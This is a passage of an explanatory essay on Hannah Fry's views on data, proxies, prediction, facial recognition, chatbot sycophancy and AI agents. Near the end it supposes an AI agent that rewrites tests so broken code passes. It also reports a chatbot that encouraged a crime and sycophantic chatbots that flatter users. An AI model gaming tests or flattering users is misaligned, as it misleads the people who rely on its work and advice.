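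Land measurement changed in a similar way. A "hide" was once the amount of land needed to support a family, so an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish in the rivers and what happened in a drought. Measuring land in acres gives much less information about whether a family can live on it, but a distant official can use the figure without knowing any of this. Categories also reflect the interests of the people who draw them up. The international classification of diseases had separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode, but put falls from trees and haystacks together under "other". The classification was probably more useful to people in cities than to farmers.

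Nguyen also describes a harm he calls "value capture", in which people forget the difference between a number and what it was meant to measure, and start to care about the number itself, as when academics pursue citations instead of understanding. This can happen even when nobody is gaming the measure. A GP who refuses advance bookings to earn a bonus, by contrast, may know that patients are worse off. Nguyen takes another example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that in international efforts against sex trafficking, countries were judged by how many traffickers they convicted. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing.

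Nguyen's account is close to Stone's but emphasizes scale more. He argues that better data cannot remove the problem, because strangers can only share information that does not depend on local knowledge. This is convincing for essays and works of art, but less so for doctors' appointments, where what the government had overlooked was easy to measure and a survey question soon covered it. Nguyen does not want to abandon data, and he accepts that relying on local experts can allow personal bias and corruption. His conclusion is therefore similar to Fry's, though he is more worried about what people stop noticing.

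### One person's chances

Even an undistorted measure of the right thing may not be enough to predict what will happen to one person. Suppose a trial shows that a treatment cuts the five-year risk of a heart attack from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report that the treatment reduces the risk by a quarter. But the difference is only half a percentage point, so doctors have to treat 200 people (1/0.005) to prevent one heart attack.

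About four of those 200 people would have a heart attack if none of them took the treatment, and about three would if they all did. The other 196 would have been fine anyway, so they would bear any cost and side effects for no benefit. Even afterwards, nobody can tell which person the treatment saved, because a doctor never sees what would have happened to the same patient without it. The trial measures only the difference between the groups, so it cannot rule out that the treatment prevented two heart attacks and caused one.

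Better predictions would still help. If doctors could pick out people with an 8 percent risk, and the treatment also cut their risk by a quarter, they would need to treat only 50 to prevent one heart attack. How much predictions can improve depends on how predictable people are. One puzzle in the passage FlowingData quotes from Fry's 2019 essay is why some children flourish at school while others who seem similar flounder.

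Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000 and had recorded nearly 13,000 pieces of information about 4,242 families by the time the children were nine. The organisers invited other researchers to predict six things about each family when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. They gave the teams the answers for half of the families and kept others back to score the predictions. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using machine learning.

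The score, called R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so it is only about 11 percent smaller than when guessing the average if the score is 0.2, and under 3 percent smaller if the score is 0.05. A simple formula that used four pieces of information, three of them about the mother, did almost as well as the best entries.

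This strongly supports Fry, but it does not show that lives are unpredictable in principle. The surveys may have missed things that mattered, such as a good teacher or an illness, and a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning. Health researchers now have far more data. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain and tested on 1.9 million in Denmark. It estimated people's rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models that each handle a single disease. These estimates are still probabilities. If the model gives 100 people a 30 percent chance of an illness and 30 of them get it, its estimate was accurate even though it did not identify which 30 would become ill.

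A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, with or without a formula. Two judges may disagree about the same defendant, and one judge may treat similar cases differently on different days. A formula at least gives the same answer for the same facts, and researchers can check its record. But it can also repeat any bias in those facts. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but police have arrested Black Americans for possession almost four times as often, so a formula that uses past arrests as a proxy for past crimes will overstate the difference in crime between the two groups. A judge who reads the same arrest record can make the same mistake, and that mistake will be harder to detect.

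## What Fry has said about AI

In her 2018 book *Hello World*, whose subjects include justice, Fry warned readers against trusting algorithms too much. She argued that algorithms pick up biases from their data and their designers. She still hoped that people would work alongside algorithms and keep the final say.

In December 2018, Fry made a similar case about AI in *Beware the perils of artificial intelligence*, an essay for Prospect magazine. She wrote that AI was "merely a revolution in computational statistics". Statistics always leaves a chance of error, so she wanted people to be more careful about where they used AI.

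### False matches

One of her examples was Rekognition, facial recognition software that Amazon sold to police forces. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used it to compare 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. None of the members was in the database, but the software falsely matched 28 of them, or about one in 19.

Measured per pair of photos, the software was very accurate. Comparing 535 faces with 25,000 mugshots involves about 13.4 million pairs, so if each of the 28 members had one false match, the software made about two mistakes per million pairs. But every extra mugshot adds another chance of a false match.

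False matches are a bigger problem when the police are looking for only a few people. Fry demonstrated the mathematics behind this in her 2019 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, as she recalled in Plus' *The Leelavati Prize 2026* (2026). She had 100 wrapped presents, five of them phones, and a scanning machine that was supposedly 80 percent accurate. If that means it correctly classifies 80 percent of the phones and 80 percent of the other presents, it will pick out four phones and 19 other presents, so only 17 percent of its picks will be phones.

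The same arithmetic applies to facial recognition, which Fry did not mention in that interview. Suppose 50 wanted people are in a crowd of 100,000, and the software recognises 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag 40 wanted people and about 2,000 innocent ones, so 98 percent of its alerts will be wrong. In the Prospect essay, Fry gave 98 percent as the highest error rate for a tool that police used at events like London's Notting Hill Carnival. The police can require a closer match for an alert, but the software will then miss more wanted people.

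London's police commissioner, Cressida Dick, had said she was "completely comfortable" with the technology. Fry thought such an error rate might be acceptable for spotting celebrities at a royal wedding, as Sky News had done with Amazon's software, but not when a mistake could lead to an arrest. Her 2019 New Yorker essay fits this view, though she did not connect the two. Amazon's recommendations can be useful even if most of them are wrong, because shoppers can ignore the bad ones.

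By 2020 she was also warning that a machine could do harm without making mistakes. In DataRobot's *Dr. Hannah Fry on the Value of Mind Blowing Mathematical Insights*, she said a system able to find every cancer cell in the body could lead to unnecessary treatment for millions of women. A cancer cell is only a proxy for a dangerous disease, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never make the patient ill.

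### Overcrowding on Mars

While promoting *Hello World*, Fry gave a talk at the Royal Society of Arts in London, where at least two people asked whether AI would wipe out humanity. DataIQ reported that she repeated a comparison by Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, who had said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overcrowding on Mars. She said nobody had replicated even the brain of a worm, which has a few hundred neurons compared with the billions in a human brain.

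Another audience member objected that many AI researchers had criticised the comparison, and that the serious worry was faulty rather than evil software. Fry replied that people who say this may have an ulterior motive. A company that sells driverless cars, for example, profits if the public believes it understands advanced AI.

The incentive is real, but pointing to it did not answer the objection, since people with something to sell can still be right. The worm example was not a good argument either, because software can do a job without copying a brain, as chess programs had shown long before 2018.

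Fry was more worried about personalised news feeds. She said that people who see different news end up arguing about different things, which she called "really, really dangerous" for democracy.

### "AI Confidential"

Her worries became more personal in *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, a three-part series that began on BBC Two on 23 February 2026. The Open University, which made the series with the BBC, says on its *AI Confidential* page that it covers a young man whose chatbot encouraged him to attempt a violent crime, the first pedestrian killed by a driverless car, and an algorithm that may have influenced a notorious murder case. Fry had mentioned the driverless car in a single sentence in Prospect, but for the series she met Rafaela Vasquez, who had been behind the wheel. At a screening, Fry said that sitting with people whose lives an algorithm had ruined changed how she saw the subjects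 she had been studying.

On Christmas Day 2021, a young man named Jaswant Singh Chail tried to break into Windsor Castle to kill the Queen with a crossbow. According to The Irish Times' *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, a court heard that he had an "emotional and sexual relationship" with a chatbot he called Sarai, and that it had encouraged him. He had created Sarai with the app Replika, whose founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Fry that the technology was no more responsible than the maker of a knife is for a stabbing. The comparison is unconvincing because a knife cannot encourage anybody, and the maker of a chatbot has some control over how readily it agrees with people.

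Fry also met Jacob van Lier, a Dutch man in a relationship with an AI companion that never criticises him. She told BBC Science Focus, in *'I don't think it's that weird'*, that she would not do it herself, but that milder relationships of this kind were like interactive romantic fiction. She was most scared that AI would gradually draw people away from each other, when many already work from home and see less of others. But she recognised that some users are lonely and have nobody else to turn to, so simply forbidding these relationships would not help them.

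Her views also shifted during filming. She was hostile at first to Justin Harrison, whose company imitates the voices of the dead, and told him that grief was an essential part of being human. Then he made a copy of her voice. Fry had recently lost her father, and talking to the copy made her imagine one last conversation with him and cry. She told BBC Science Focus that the technology might help some people through the worst stage of grief, though perhaps not as a permanent solution.

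The interviews in the series show a few people's experiences in detail, but they cannot show how common those experiences are. The Covid statistics Fry wrote about in 2021 had the opposite weakness, because they did not capture what it was like to lose someone.

### Chatbots that agree

Many people use chatbots as therapists, and Fry thinks this can reinforce what they already believe. She told BBC Science Focus that someone who describes an argument to a chatbot is likely to come away convinced that only the other person was wrong. A human therapist would listen but might also suggest another way of looking at it. She said using chatbots this way made it easy for people to start "self-radicalising".

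This worry resembles her earlier one about news feeds, although she did not link them in the interview. A news feed shows different people different information, whereas a chatbot can repeat one person's version of events back to them more persuasively.

She also discussed sycophancy in an interview with New Scientist. According to daniliants-com.pages.dev's summary, *AI Isn't as Powerful as We Think*, she thought companies faced a dilemma because users like a chatbot that encourages them and may leave if it is too honest, but make bad decisions if it always agrees. She had heard of people who left their partners, quit their jobs or lost money on shares after treating a chatbot as an authority. OpenAI had faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that users had seemed to like.

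Praise from a sycophantic chatbot is weak evidence that a plan is good. Suppose half of a user's plans are good, and the chatbot praises 95 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the bad ones. Its praise then raises the chance that a plan is good from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

Fry tells chatbots to push back, look for her biases and not be sycophantic. She repeats this during a conversation because they tend to drift back into agreement. This may help, but a chatbot that finds fault with every plan because its user told it to is no more informative than one that praises everything. According to the summary, Fry doesn't think individual users can solve the problem and wants companies to design their products differently. She told BBC Science Focus that they could, for example, detect signs of distress or addiction in users.

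The trust in machine output that worried Fry in 2018 is still her main concern in these remarks, but different people are now at risk. Unlike the members of Congress whose faces were compared with mugshots by software, chatbot users choose the product and often enjoy it, which makes the harm harder for them to notice.

Explaining why she had kept her tears in the programme, Fry also said that the AI revolution should be "done with us, and not to us". She did not mention her 2020 essay on experiments, but the principle is close to informed consent, and that essay criticised companies for testing people without public scrutiny.

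### Agents that act and agents that cheat

Fry has more recently raised concerns about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users instead of only answering questions. She gave BBC Science Focus the example of an agent that books a holiday by checking its user's diary and budget, negotiating with travel companies and paying. But a travel company may have its own agent, and the customer cannot be sure that the two will reach a deal in the customer's interest. Because much of the world's infrastructure depends on the internet, she could also imagine far worse outcomes, such as an agent shutting down Spain's electricity. She added that AI companies know about this risk and are trying to reduce it.

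An AI agent can cause a blackout without being evil, so Fry's worry in 2026 was close to the objection she had dismissed at the Royal Society of Arts.

AI agents can also go wrong by finding an easy way to get a good score, an example of Goodhart's law. (This is a comparison, as Fry's essay did not discuss AI agents.) Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. The agent can fix the program or rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. If its training rewarded passing tests and nobody checked how it passed them, it may have learned to do whichever is easier.

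### Whether worrying helps

Fry thinks people should worry about AI because nothing will change if they don't. "There's power in the worry," she told BBC Science Focus. In the New Scientist interview, she compared AI with the Y2K problem. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared the machines would mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers repaired a lot of software, and few serious failures followed. Fry hopes people will look back on AI the same way, as a danger they avoided because they took it seriously.

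When worry leads people to prevent a problem, it can look needless afterwards. Nobody can rerun 1999 without the Y2K repairs to see how much trouble they prevented. Worry also has to lead to useful work. People who fear an AI takeover, which Fry still considered a fantasy in 2026, would take different precautions from people who fear flattery by AI.

Fry does not want worry to stop people using AI. She uses it as a tutor and for programming, and said it extended her abilities as well as saving her time. She could imagine AI solving nuclear fusion or curing all diseases, but called this as much a fantasy as AI taking over.

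### AGI

In 2018 Fry said that AI was "a long, long way" from matching the human brain. By 2026 she described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as close. She found the term hazy, but said in *AI Isn’t as Powerful as We Think*, the New Scientist interview, that if it meant AI at least as good as most people at any task involving a computer, it was "really not far away at all". She expected "seismic changes" within five to ten years.

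This is a large change, partly because she used a different definition of AI. In 2018 she judged AI by whether anyone had copied a brain, and in 2026 by what it could do at a computer. AI had become far better at computer tasks by then, which didn't require anyone to copy a brain.

Fry still warned against treating AI as a god whose knowledge nobody may question. She thought people tend to see a mind in anything that uses language, and she had met an otherwise ordinary woman who was convinced that AI was a new alien species. According to the summary of the interview, Fry called AI "a really capable spreadsheet", which sounds much like her phrase about computational statistics. The description does not contradict her forecast, since a spreadsheet that does most office work could transform the economy, but it is less helpful for explaining an agent that plans a task and carries it out.

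BBC Two also showed *The Future with Hannah Fry* in 2026. The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) reviewed an October episode about machine learning, and its headline raised the possibility that AI could treat people as people have treated gorillas in zoos. But the channel was already showing a series of that name in June, according to TV Guide's *The Future with Hannah Fry*, and Fry had presented episodes under the same title for Bloomberg since March 2023. The October episode may therefore be an old one, which makes it weak evidence of her views at that time.

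### The limits of AI in mathematics

Fry was more specific about mathematics in the New Scientist interview. According to the summary, she said AI is good at interpolation, which means filling the gaps between things people already know. It could find unexplored links within the existing map of mathematics, but it could not extend the map or invent truly new abstractions. As a test, she proposed giving an AI everything people knew in 1900. She thought it would not come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

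On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

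Finding the proof took more than fast calculation. Such systems work rather like a research team, according to Pagel (2026) in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* They start from existing research, choose an approach and divide the problem into smaller statements, which they try to prove separately. They make several attempts at once, while some agents check on the others and drop failing approaches. A human poses the question and guides the work.

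The proof contradicts the plain sense of Fry's claim. An AI working with a mathematician settled a question that had been open for more than 160 years, which surely extends the map. AI has also helped to overturn what experts believed. Pagel lists two other conjectures that it helped to disprove in 2026, the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had widely expected to be true.

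Fry could reply that the proof is still interpolation, because it starts from known mathematics and answers a question a human asked. But every proof starts from known mathematics, and if interpolation includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, it isn't much of a limit on what AI can do.

Her claim about new abstractions is harder to judge. Pagel thinks the proof almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but nobody has read all of it. Alpöge estimates that a version written for people would be more than 250,000 pages long. Mathematicians cannot tell whether Claude invented important new ideas or combined a huge number of old ones until they have worked through the proof.

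Fry's general relativity test also remains open. Einstein had to work out what a new theory of gravity should look like, whereas Riemann left a precise statement for others to prove. The closest case Pagel mentions is a candidate quantum theory of gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist, developed over months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A computer can check a proof, but physicists will need evidence from nature to know whether a theory of gravity is true. Fry's test would also be hard to run fairly, because an AI trained only on writing from before 1900 would have far less to learn from than today's models.

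Fry was not unusual in underestimating AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before the announcement. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the most difficult kind of thinking. Fry does not seem to have commented publicly on the proof.

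### The Google DeepMind podcast

Fry also presents *The Podcast* for Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models. The credits state that the company commissioned it. Her guests include the company's researchers. In one episode, she discusses Gemini and AGI with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seven years after their previous conversation.

Google DeepMind advertises the podcast as "No hype. No spin", but a company that commissions a programme about itself has an interest in how it is portrayed. Fry made a similar point in 2018, when she said companies could profit from what the public believed about AI. Published criticism of her role is hard to find, as is any public reply from her about her independence.

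Nothing in her public statements shows that the work has changed her opinions. She became more confident about AGI during years when AI improved rapidly, and many people with no connection to the company changed their minds too. Her warnings about sycophancy and agents apply to Google's products as much as to anyone else's. The podcast is still a company's account of its own work rather than independent journalism.
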